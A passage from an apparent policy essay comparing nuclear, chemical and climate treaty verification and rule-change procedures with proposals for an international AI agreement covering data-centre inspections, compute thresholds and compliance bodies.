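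Besides requiring longer declarations, the protocol gives inspectors "complementary access". They can visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. At Tuwaitha, this would have let them into the buildings next door. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory checks for particles of enriched uranium. If the state can't admit them to such a place, it must try to satisfy them another way, for example by letting them sample nearby. The agency may not use complementary access "mechanistically or systematically" to check declarations, so it needs a reason for each visit.

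The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA counted 144 states with one in force in June 2025. Of these, 138 also had the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons. A year later 140 states had both, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*. At the end of 2024, 47 states had the comprehensive agreement without the protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. They included Argentina and Brazil, which have both enriched uranium. The EU told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that the protocol was indispensable for assurance that a state has no undeclared material.

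An AI inspectorate that could enter only registered data centres would be in the same position as the IAEA at Tuwaitha. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this by making wider access a condition of membership from the start. The IAEA had to ask for wider access after most states had joined the NPT on easier terms, and nearly thirty years later some still decline to grant it.

### Judging a state as a whole

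As well as judging individual plants, the IAEA now checks about once a year whether everything it knows about a country is consistent, a process called state evaluation. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the streams, so a state that wanted to hide a programme would have to keep all of them consistent.

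If the agency finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity in a state with both agreements, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. The IAEA reports that it drew this conclusion for 75 of 137 such states for 2024. For another 61, it could conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use, usually because its evaluation was still going on. A state with the broader conclusion can expect fewer routine inspections, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

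Russia and several other governments objected in the early 2010s that this method gave the secretariat too much discretion and let hostile intelligence services influence its findings. The concern is reasonable, because a finding based on a measured quantity of plutonium is easier to defend than one based on an analyst's overall impression. But the older method, which avoided such judgements, had failed to detect Iraq's programme.

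The same cross-checking could work for AI. Suppose a government registers 20,000 chips at one site, which need 28 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. If exporters' records show that 30,000 chips went there and the grid supplies 42 megawatts, inspectors have a good reason to visit. The extra power might run ordinary computers and the extra chips might still be in a warehouse, but the government would have to explain both.

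Krawec went through 24 of the IAEA's tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each, rating how feasible it would be technically, institutionally, politically and within a year. The paper discusses three in detail:

- The IAEA's Open Source Information System searches news, journals and social media for nuclear keywords, adds new items twice a day and tags them by country and plant. Analysts then confirm or discard each one. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without any government's consent.
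- Under the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, states tell the agency more than they have to, or report more often. AI companies already publish documents on their models' abilities and risks, and could add summaries of computation or results of outside audits. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible.
- A Physical Inventory Listing itemises all the nuclear material at a plant. The AI version would be a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates it low, because no international body can demand one.

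The low rating for hardware lists reflects current politics. If governments created a compliance body, a hardware list would be one of the easier things to check. The open-source database would be useful sooner, but it can only include information that companies and governments let become public, and it would probably contain the least about military projects.

### The chemical challenge inspection

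The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the strongest right of entry in the three treaty families. Any member can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state must let the inspectors in. The request must explain the suspected violation and give the evidence for it. If the convention's council later finds that the accuser abused the right, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

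The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes 31 of the 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. Eleven members can therefore save a request by abstaining, or nine if the accuser and the accused both have seats. Most international bodies require a majority before they act, which lets a state delay action by finding allies, but here the accused state's allies must find 31 votes within 12 hours to stop the inspection.

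The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of its verification annex, sets out the timetable for an undeclared site:

- At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the OPCW tells the state which site they want to see.
- Within 12 hours of their landing, the state starts to record every vehicle that leaves the site.
- Within 36 hours, it brings the team to the site's perimeter, where the inspectors can take air and soil samples and check departing vehicles.
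- Within 108 hours, it lets them inside.

A state can have five days between the first notice of an inspection and the inspectors' entry to the site. Inspectors can enter a declared chemical plant sooner, usually within 27 hours of landing. No citizen of the accusing or accused state may be on the inspection team. The accusing state may send an observer, but the accused state can refuse to admit them. The final report must then record the refusal.

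Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, meaning they negotiate with the state over what they see. The state may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that the analysis reveals nothing else about a company's process. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation.

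Random choice protects more than one might expect. Suppose a site has 20 similar buildings, two of them contain something forbidden, and inspectors may pick ten after they arrive. The chance that they miss both is

(10/20) × (9/19) ≈ 24%

They would therefore have about a 75% chance of finding at least one while leaving half the site unseen. If they could pick only five buildings, that chance would fall to about 45%.

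### Why nobody has requested one

No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years. Members asked the staff in 2003, and again in 2008, to stay ready to conduct one (OPCW, 2025).

Researchers documented at least 336 chemical attacks during Syria's civil war, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). Many of them came after Syria had joined the convention, yet nobody requested a challenge inspection. Some defenders of the convention take the disuse of these inspections as a sign of success, because a government that expects inspectors within days has less reason to cheat. That may be true of some states, but it can't explain why nobody requested an inspection of Syria.

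The accuser also takes a risk. It has to reveal some of its evidence, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim it has been cleared. The accused may also retaliate with its own request. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its early years but never asked for an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments don't use the procedure when a great power backs the violator.

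Governments also have gentler options, such as asking one another for an explanation, which is due within ten days. In October 2021, 45 states formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied largely with questions of its own, and no state requested an inspection. A state that believes it is the victim can invite the OPCW onto its own territory. Britain did so after the Salisbury poisonings in 2018, and Ukraine has done so several times, most recently for the visit reported in CBW Magazine (2025). The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, but *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that no official OPCW investigation of Russia followed. Inspectors invited by the victim can test samples from the battlefield, but they can't search the factory that may have made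 the weapon.

The risks to the accuser and the protection given by patrons explain this disuse better than deterrence does. Disuse also makes the next request harder, since rivals could call the first one unprecedented. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore have an AI treaty trigger inspections automatically when monitoring shows an anomaly in computing, so that no government has to accuse another. The trigger would need to be set carefully, because if it reacted to every unexplained jump in a data centre's power use, inspectors would spend their time on cooling faults and governments would soon press to have it switched off.

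### Resident inspectors at missile plants

The United States and the Soviet Union permanently stationed inspectors at each other's factories, so neither had to accuse the other to get an inspection. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, still made a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. Satellite photographs of a closed container could not show which missile was inside.

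Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile and in some cases x-ray it, but according to Scher and colleagues they could not go inside the plant.

Under this arrangement, inspectors could continuously check one narrow question while learning few of the host's secrets. It was also reciprocal, so a country that expelled the inspectors would expect its own to be expelled in return. But it was expensive, and it suited two countries with a few plants each. START I also used continuous monitoring, but New START, which took effect in 2011, replaced it with periodic visits and data exchanges. Wasil and colleagues suggest that cost and greater trust may explain the change.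 Russia later halted inspections, which showed that the trust had not lasted.

Inspectors outside a data centre could measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic, but Scher and colleagues think this would give some clues rather than reasonable assurance. A missile has to leave the factory by truck, whereas the forbidden activity in a data centre happens entirely inside. They conclude that inspectors would probably have to go in.

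### Inspectors in the data centre

MIRI's draft agreement requires "continuous on-site verification" of chip use at every declared cluster. The technical body would choose among resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and devices on the chips. If none of these gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The IAEA already monitors nuclear plants around the clock with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

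Inspectors could also make the operator declare each job and then rerun some of them to see whether the results match. Suppose that they divide the month's declared computation into equal slices and 5% of the slices are false. If they rerun 60 slices chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false slice is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The method takes little computation if the slice is small, but it needs the original code and data. Large AI computations also don't always repeat exactly, so the inspectors and the operator would have to agree on how close the match must be.

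Before the American and Chinese inspectors approved a monitored training run, they would have to confirm that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The draft gives them only supervised access to the code and data, and bars them from taking data or storage devices away. Joint approval resembles the INF arrangement in that each rival uses its own inspectors, but it goes further, because an inspector at Votkinsk could not stop the factory from making a permitted missile.

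MIRI's draft adapts the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections for suspected secret sites, but each request would need the council's consensus instead of going ahead by default. Once the council agreed, the state would have 24 hours to open the site. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year, and both the accusing and the accused state would have to accept the inspectors.

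The 24-hour limit is a sensible change from the chemical timetable, because computation leaves no residue to sample after five days. MIRI's consensus rule is a bad one, because it would let China or the United States block an inspection alone. Under the chemical rule, China could not stop an inspection of a Chinese site even with 30 other governments on its side. A compromise would be to let either council member order an inspection of the other, and to rely on the yearly cap to prevent harassment.

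Restrictions on research would need a different kind of access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the problem that better data and algorithms would keep AI advancing even under a perfect limit on computation. MIRI's draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so interviewing many of them is practical. But inspectors would find it much harder to establish whether a conversation about algorithms violated the restrictions than whether a truck contains a missile.

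The other proposals are less demanding, since Belfield's agency would add inspection visits last and Trager and colleagues would normally leave them to national regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the OPCW's inspections as an important precedent for checking hardware, and expects that an AI body would depend on states' consent, as the IAEA does.

The inspectorate would also need people who understand what they are inspecting. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate paying IAEA or OPCW salaries could hire people to count chips, but it would struggle to keep anyone who could judge an unfamiliar training method.

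### Which checks work now

The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it is possible, now or soon, to verify how much computing power a developer has, where it is, how much of it goes to training, and whether the developer followed an agreed testing procedure. The Board does not think anyone can yet verify a model's inner workings reliably enough to convince another party.

| Check | What it can show | Readiness |
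|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Announced models, data centres and chip shipments | Usable now, without anyone's consent |
| Inspectors who count chips and audit records | What hardware is there and what the operator says it did | Usable now, if the state grants access |
| Slower cables between chips | That the chips can serve users but are poorly suited to large-scale training | Workable with the training methods of 2025 |
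| Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips | The result of an agreed test, without revealing the model | Partly usable, but may not withstand a determined state |
| Tamper-detecting power and network meters | Energy use and traffic between chips | Needs development, and can't show what was computed |
| Verification built into new chips | Chosen facts about a training run | Years away |
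| Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings | Whether the model is dangerous | Not reliable enough |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into chips, which ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years for chips that a capable state could not easily tamper with, and knew of little progress in the year after that estimate appeared. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

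An agreement that started today would therefore have to rely on inspectors on site. They could check a limit on computation, but a limit on dangerous abilities would be harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harm in advance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but someone judging an AI system's abilities has to be about as capable as the people or systems under inspection.

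### Would effective inspection give away secrets?

Any inspection thorough enough to catch a violation could also expose secrets, which is the worry that led Trager and colleagues to propose keeping foreign inspectors away from companies. An inspector may be able to memorise the idea behind a better training method, and the data centres that a rival most wants to see may belong to an army or an intelligence service.

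Managed access is the usual way to protect secrets during inspections, and nuclear inspectors have shown that it can work. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium is both a commercial and a military secret. In the early 1980s, the countries that were building enrichment plants agreed with the IAEA and Euratom on how to let inspectors into the halls where the centrifuges run. Inspectors can request short-notice entry a limited number of times a year. They follow a set route and see enough of the layout to check that nobody has rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium, without learning how the centrifuges work.

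The right of access under the chemical weapons treaty has been tested less. Companies have accepted routine inspections for decades, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors have therefore tried managed access at a suspected weapons site only in exercises. They don't know how much a state with something to hide would cover up, or whether the council would accept its claim to have made "every reasonable effort".

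Managed access can protect AI developers' secrets when inspectors have a narrow question to answer. An inspector can count chips without reading any code, and can check that slow cables connect them without learning what model they run. Confidential computing does the same for software. A developer supplies a model, an evaluator supplies a test, and both examine the program that will combine them. Each side then sees only the final score, much as a laboratory under managed access reports only whether a listed chemical is present. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes using such checks, run on the chip itself, for ordinary certification and sending auditors only when someone disputes the result.

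MIRI's draft makes less use of this than it could, because its inspectors need the code itself to confirm that the developer used no forbidden technique. For military and intelligence data centres, however, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. The exception could also weaken the agreement, since rivals would be more suspicious of a secret military project than of a commercial chatbot.

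Neutral data centres might reduce the conflict. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes them as sites that rival states would build and guard together, so that each could run sensitive computations without trusting the other's hardware. They would suit occasional tests better than everyday military work, because defence ministries would not move that work to a building they share with a rival.

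The objection is therefore much stronger against inspections of a model's capabilities or training than against inspections of how much computing power a site has and roughly how its owner uses it. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more openness the more danger they perceive. A first agreement could limit inspectors to checking chip counts, cabling and power.

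## Who may change the rules

Inspectors check a state against the rules it has accepted, and rules on AI could go out of date within months. Somebody has to be able to change them. People who want an international body to "legislate" may have any of four acts in mind, and these demand very different things of a government:

- an amendment, in which member states change the treaty's main text and normally each ratify the change, often through parliament;
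- a change to a technical annex, in which members alter a list or a number through a quicker procedure that they accepted when they joined;
- a binding decision, in which a council or conference uses a power the treaty gives it, with no ratification afterwards;
- advice, such as a safety standard that states are free to ignore.

The UN Security Council has gone furthest in making rules by its own decision, without asking states to ratify a treaty. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 ordered every UN member to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. Only the Council's 15 members voted on it, but it also bound the other 176 UN members. Several of them objected that the Council should not legislate for all states.

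### Why nobody has amended the NPT

An amendment to the NPT needs the votes of a majority of its parties, currently 96 of 191. The treaty text published by UNODA requires that majority to include all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that sits on the IAEA's board when the proposal circulates. The same governments must then ratify the amendment. More than 30 governments therefore have a veto, which they can use by never ratifying. An amendment that took effect would bind only the states that had ratified it.

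The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it. Instead, they hold a review conference every five years, where they can agree by consensus on how to apply the existing text. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed document.

The NPT also leaves inspectors' rights to a separate safeguards agreement between each state and the IAEA, so the agency's board could not widen access by a vote after the discoveries in Iraq. In the mid-1990s the board divided its reforms into two parts. The agency immediately began the measures that existing agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples in places inspectors could already enter. The rest went into the Additional Protocol, which each government had to accept for itself.

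Under this arrangement, a state can stop following even a modest rule change after accepting it. In 2003 Iran accepted the newer rule that a state must report a nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. In 2007 it said it was returning to the old rule. The IAEA replied that a state could not drop the rule on its own, but had no way to make Iran comply.

Amendment by majority can be slow too. In 1999 the IAEA's conference approved a larger board, but more than 25 years later the change has not taken effect because fewer than the required two-thirds of members have accepted it.

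The IAEA's safety standards are binding only for its own work and the projects it assists. Elsewhere they are advice, but other organisations have made some of them binding. The international codes for dangerous goods at sea and in the air incorporate the IAEA's rules on packaging radioactive cargo, so an airline that ignores them can break aviation law. Tests written by AI safety institutes could become binding in the same way if the EU or another large market required them. Experts can revise such standards without waiting for ratification.

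### How Novichok agents got onto the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts its principles in the main text and its lists of chemicals in an annex. Amending the main text is very hard because a majority of all members must vote for the amendment, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records how members first used the simplified procedure for changing the annex. A member sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who evaluates it. The Executive Council then makes a recommendation, which stands if no member objects within 90 days. If any member objects, the next conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, and a state can avoid it only by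 leaving the convention.

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them off the Chemical Weapons Convention's original list for fear of exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. That June, Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent and died in early July.

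Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, sets out what happened next:

- On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to the most restricted list.
- On 30 November Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, made a rival proposal with five parts.
- On 14 January 2019 the council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself but did not block the decision.
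- On 25 February the council voted down the Russian package, mainly because the OPCW's staff thought that one part failed the criteria for the list.
- On 9 April Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's.
- In September Russia dropped the disputed part, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW (2019), 600 days after the joint proposal and 27 months after the attack. Without Russia's objection, they could have taken effect about eight months earlier, around October 2019. But Russia could not have stopped the listing alone, because a two-thirds majority could have outvoted it. That probably made a compromise more attractive, and the result was good for a treaty whose members were accusing one another of murder.

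The list was soon out of date again. In August 2020, ten weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned Alexei Navalny. Kelle reports that the laboratories found a nerve agent that was not on any of the lists, although its structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that another family of Novichoks was still missing.

Using the unlisted agent was still illegal because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it is listed. The lists only determine what states must declare and open to inspection, so the slow update weakened these checks without narrowing the ban.

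An AI treaty could copy this by banning superintelligence in general terms and putting the compute thresholds in an annex. The opening article of MIRI's draft contains such a ban. But a general ban would be less effective for AI than for chemicals, because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, whereas a chemist who makes a nerve agent knows what it is for. If the threshold in the annex is out of date, a company can train a dangerous model while believing that it is within the rules.

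The Chemical Weapons Convention also excludes some matters from the quick procedure, including the rules for challenge inspections. Members can update the list of chemicals quickly, but they cannot use a "technical" change to widen or narrow the right to search a country.

### Consensus and self-chosen targets in the climate treaties

The UN climate conference has never adopted a general voting rule, because governments could not agree on how large a majority to require. It therefore takes nearly all its decisions by consensus, meaning that no government formally objects. In Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of governments, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, kept the conference from adopting a deal that most others supported. In Cancún a year later, the Mexican chair declared a consensus while Bolivia was still objecting. A small country can therefore sometimes block a decision, depending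 on whether the chair is willing to overrule it and on the mood among the other governments.

Binding targets made the process even slower. The Kyoto Protocol's first emissions limits ran out in 2012. That December the parties adopted an amendment setting new limits for 2013 to 2020, but three-quarters of them had to accept it before it could take effect. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

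The Paris Agreement avoids this problem by letting each government write its own target, without a vote by other governments. Each government submits a new target every five years, which is supposed to go further than the last, and may strengthen its target at any time. The conference adopts common reporting rules that states must follow, but most of its other decisions are recommendations.

Letting countries set their own limits would work badly for AI if companies could move. A developer could train in the country with the highest compute threshold, and governments would have a reason to compete for the business.

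The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, comes closer to real rule-making power. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the treaty already controls, and the new schedule binds all of them without ratification. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Members have tightened the schedules several times without ever needing a vote. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment that each state ratifies.

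### How quickly a compute threshold goes stale

A list of nerve agents can survive a two-year update. A compute threshold may not. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so developers need a sixth of the computation for the same result. At that rate, what took 10^25 operations takes far fewer two years later:

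10^25 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^23

By then, a threshold of 10^25 operations would let through models about as capable as those that took 3.6 × 10^26 operations to train when governments set the threshold. To keep the threshold equally strict, governments would have to halve it about every four and a half months.

The table shows how much efficiency would improve, at the same rate, over the interval each procedure involves. Two of the intervals come from work that Scholefield and colleagues review. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds every couple of months, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise them.

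| Interval | Where it comes from | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Heim and Koessler's suggestion | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | Miotti and Wasil's yearly meeting | 6 times |
| 600 days | The Novichok listing, from proposal to effect | 19 times |
| 3 years | Review conferences in MIRI's draft | 216 times |

These figures assume that one average rate holds for years and applies equally to every ability, which is surely wrong. But a three-year cycle would be safe only if the rate were far lower. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, a threshold would be eight times too high by the end of the cycle.

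Developers have already trained strong models below some of the existing compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and they count both among the near-frontier models of 2025. Both fall below the European threshold of 10^25 and far below the American one of 10^26. Developers publish so little that confident estimates exist for only some models, so a regulator who relied on public figures might not know which models had crossed a threshold. Scher and colleagues also name large-scale use of chips and better algorithms as the two drivers of AI development, so compute is still worth measuring even though the thresholds may need to change.

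### How the AI proposals would change their numbers

Scher and colleagues give the technical body's Director-General an unusual emergency power. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that counts as large, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. To see whether the limits need revising, the technical body can test models trained within them.

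The technical body can also revise its list of approved methods for monitored training runs, which could matter as much to a company as moving the threshold. One advantage of listing approved methods rather than forbidden ones is that it avoids publicizing dangerous methods. Western governments likewise worried that naming Novichoks would publicize them.

The draft's rule for amending the treaty's main text goes further than any of the precedents. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. Other members may make suggestions, but the council need not adopt them, and the amendment doesn't require other members' ratification. Washington and Beijing could thus rewrite every other member's obligations. A country that disagreed could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For the Netherlands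 or South Korea, that would mean surrendering part of a major industry.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes an International Superintelligence Agency. The draft includes the same 30-day emergency power, but no member can veto changes to the numbers. The agency's council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten of the fifteen members make a quorum, so as few as six governments could lower the limit on training for the whole world. The main text is much harder to change because any one member can block an amendment by rejecting it, and unlike the chemical convention, the draft provides no later vote to overcome the objection. The annotations say this rigidity follows the NPT, but they describe the NPT's rule as a simple majority of the parties and omit the vetoes that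 make it rigid.

Under the certification plan proposed by Trager and colleagues, the international standards are formally only advisory. But a country that ignored them would lose its certificate and could lose export markets, so a government with a large AI industry would have little choice but to follow them. One of the plan's models is the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that can't or won't follow a standard must tell the other states how its own rules differ.

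| Proposal | Who proposes a new threshold or standard | Who decides | Who can veto | Can a state opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Director-General | Two-member council | United States and China | Only by leaving |
| International Superintelligence Agency | Director-General | 15-seat council, by majority | Nobody | Only by leaving |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Open | Open | Open | Yes, at the cost of its certificate |
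| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Safety institutes | Safety institutes; voting open | Open | Open |
| Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | Member states | Members, through protocols | Each state, for itself | Yes, by not ratifying a protocol |

The consensus rule protects against short-term pressure to relax the limits, as Scher and colleagues argue, but it makes tightening them just as hard. If the United States and China disagree, the existing threshold stays in place, and it permits more every month as algorithms improve. A council in which either country could lower the threshold, but both had to agree to raise it, would fit the drafters' aim better. Each country would be giving up a lot, though, since its rival could halt its permitted research at will. A fixed limit on how far one vote can lower the threshold would make that less alarming.

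### Do binding rules need fresh consent?

Many people would object to any of these arrangements on democratic grounds. They would argue that rules need the consent of the people they bind, which citizens of a democracy give through lawmakers they can vote out. No electorate chose the experts at a foreign headquarters or can remove them, so on this view they may advise but not make binding rules.

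The need for consent is hard to dispute, but legislatures routinely consent to rules they haven't seen. For example, they let a national agency set the limit on lead in drinking water and change it as the science changes. People accept this partly because the legislature can take the power back by passing an ordinary law. One parliament cannot rewrite an international body's mandate and can only withdraw its own country. If withdrawing means handing over the country's AI chips, its consent to the body's rules is weak.

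The expert staff would lack a mandate, but in most of the proposals governments have the last word. How much this helps citizens depends on which governments hold the votes. Under MIRI's draft, American voters would have their president's representative on the council, while Brazilian or German voters would have no representative. Under the fifteen-seat council, American voters would have one vote, which unelected governments could help to outvote.

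The conclusion follows only if an earlier act of consent can't cover later rules. The D.C. Circuit, an American appeals court, came close to that position in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes. The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to stop producing it by 2005, except for uses that the treaty's members agreed were critical. The members later approved an amount for the United States and attached conditions, such as drawing on existing stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for allowing more new production than those decisions permitted.

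The court ruled against the group, holding that the members' later decisions were political commitments between governments rather than law that an American judge could enforce. It reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or let foreign governments change a treaty without the Senate's consent. Either would have raised serious constitutional problems, so the court read the statute to avoid them.

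This is a problem for an American statute that simply refers to "the threshold currently in force under the treaty", because a company could argue that any number adopted after ratification does not bind it. But the ruling is narrower than the objection. The court did not release the United States from its commitments to other countries, or decide the status of the Montreal Protocol's formal adjustments to phase-out schedules, which Congress had expressly mentioned in the Clean Air Act. Companies also still had to obey the EPA's own regulation on methyl bromide. Congress could likewise tell an American agency to adopt each new international threshold as a domestic rule. Agencies can do this quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department published sweeping controls on chip exports, and some took effect the same day.

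### What consent costs in speed

Several devices would bring later rules closer to what a parliament had agreed to, and they differ greatly in how much time they take.

Governments give up the least control under a narrow mandate. A parliament could approve a range for the threshold in advance, say from 10^24 down to 10^22 operations, and let the international body choose the number within it, which could then take days. At a sixfold yearly gain, the range would last a little over two and a half years before governments needed a new one. They could also ratify a schedule under which the threshold falls automatically unless the council votes to pause it. The Montreal Protocol's phase-out dates worked much like this. Another advantage of a schedule is that deadlock leads to a stricter limit.

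However, authority over thresholds would not be enough by itself for long. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations within weeks, and clusters of that size are outside MIRI's system. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100s. That would affect university laboratories and small firms that never expected to answer to an international body, and a parliament could reasonably insist on voting on the change.

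A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless someone renews it. The clause doesn't delay the rule's start, so it suits emergencies, but renewals take up diplomats' time later. MIRI's 30-day period seems too short, because a government that wanted the old threshold back would only need to put off a decision for a month. Six months would give the council time to examine the evidence and would still force a vote.

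Allowing opt-outs adds little delay to a rule change but can make the new rule ineffective. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a member that objects in time is not bound by a change to the hunting rules. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and still hunts whales. Most members of an AI treaty could safely have the same right, because they have no frontier developers. The few countries that do have them would be the most likely to opt out, and even one of them doing so could defeat the rule's purpose. Other members could refuse to sell chips to that country, but if it then accepted the rule, pressure would be a large part of the reason.

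Requiring approval by each parliament gives the strongest consent but is by far the slowest method, as the Kyoto amendment showed. Under a compromise in the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may change the Act's compute threshold itself, but the European Parliament or the member governments can reject the change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. They can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. At the sixfold annual rate, algorithms would become 1.6 times as efficient in three months and 2.4 times in six. A regulator could allow for this delay by setting the threshold somewhat lower to begin with.

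An AI treaty could use the same method for ordinary changes and keep immediate, temporary powers for emergencies. The right to enter a country's data centres, the list of who must accept inspection and the voting rules rarely need to change as quickly as algorithms do. Requiring national parliaments to approve changes to these would therefore cause little harmful delay, and it would prevent a technical committee from imposing obligations that governments never agreed to.

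## Who decides that a rule was broken, and what follows

Once inspectors have gathered evidence, a compliance case can involve four decisions. Investigators establish the facts, for example that a victim's blood contains traces of sarin. A body with legal authority decides whether those facts amount to a breach. If more than one party could be responsible, somebody has to decide which one was. Finally, somebody chooses a penalty.

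An international body can agree on the facts and still not find a breach. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, close to weapons grade. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance. Outsiders have argued ever since about whether South Korea's cooperation with the inspectors or its close alliance with the United States mattered more.

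| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who establishes facts | IAEA staff | OPCW staff | Expert reviewers | Expert reviewers |
| Who finds a breach | Board of Governors | Executive Council and conference | Enforcement branch of the compliance committee | A committee, which can only record facts such as a missing report |
| Who names the culprit | Seldom an issue, as the state answers for its plants | OPCW investigators, in Syria since 2018 | Not an issue | Not an issue |
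| Who penalises | Board and conference (membership benefits), Security Council (sanctions) | Conference (membership rights), Security Council (sanctions) | Enforcement branch | Nobody |
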